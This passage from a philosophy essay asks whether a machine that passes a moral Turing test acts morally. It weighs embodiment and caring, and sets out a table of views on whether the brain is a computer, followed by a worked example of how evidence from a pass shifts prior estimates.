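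Premise 1 is weak if acting for moral reasons only means being guided by the considerations that make an action right, because a robot might do that without feeling anything. The premise is more plausible if acting for moral reasons means caring about the resident.

A living body could also matter to morality even if not every moral judgement requires one. Turing thought it would be idiotic to build a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream, but he conceded that the inability to enjoy them makes other things harder, including friendliness between people and machines. A nurse who stays past the end of her shift gives up sleep she needs. A robot that stays gives up nothing comparable, so it may not deserve the same credit even if it does the right thing.

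### Four combinations

People who agree about whether the brain is a computer can therefore disagree about moral machines. If a machine passes a demanding moral Turing test, their conclusions about it should depend on whether they think passing is enough for acting morally.

| Is the brain a computer? | Is passing enough? | What follows for a machine that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It acts morally. The likeness to the brain may make this less surprising, but the verdict doesn't depend on it. |
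| No | Yes | It acts morally, though it works differently from a person. |
| Yes | No | The question stays open. An inspector could look for the computation that produces moral judgement in people, but finding it would settle the matter only if computation is enough. |
| No | No | The question stays open. Somebody has to say what in people makes them moral agents, and find out whether the machine has it or can do without it. |

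The table treats a pass as either proof or no proof. If a pass is treated as evidence, the brain question can also matter by changing how likely it seemed beforehand that such a machine could act for moral reasons. Someone who thinks that brains and computers do the same kind of thing might start at 50 per cent, and a pass on the searching test described earlier would raise that to about 95 per cent. Someone who thinks the brain works quite differently from any computer might start at 10 per cent, and the same pass would raise that only to about 69 per cent. A pass on a harder test would bring their estimates closer together, even if they never agreed about the brain.
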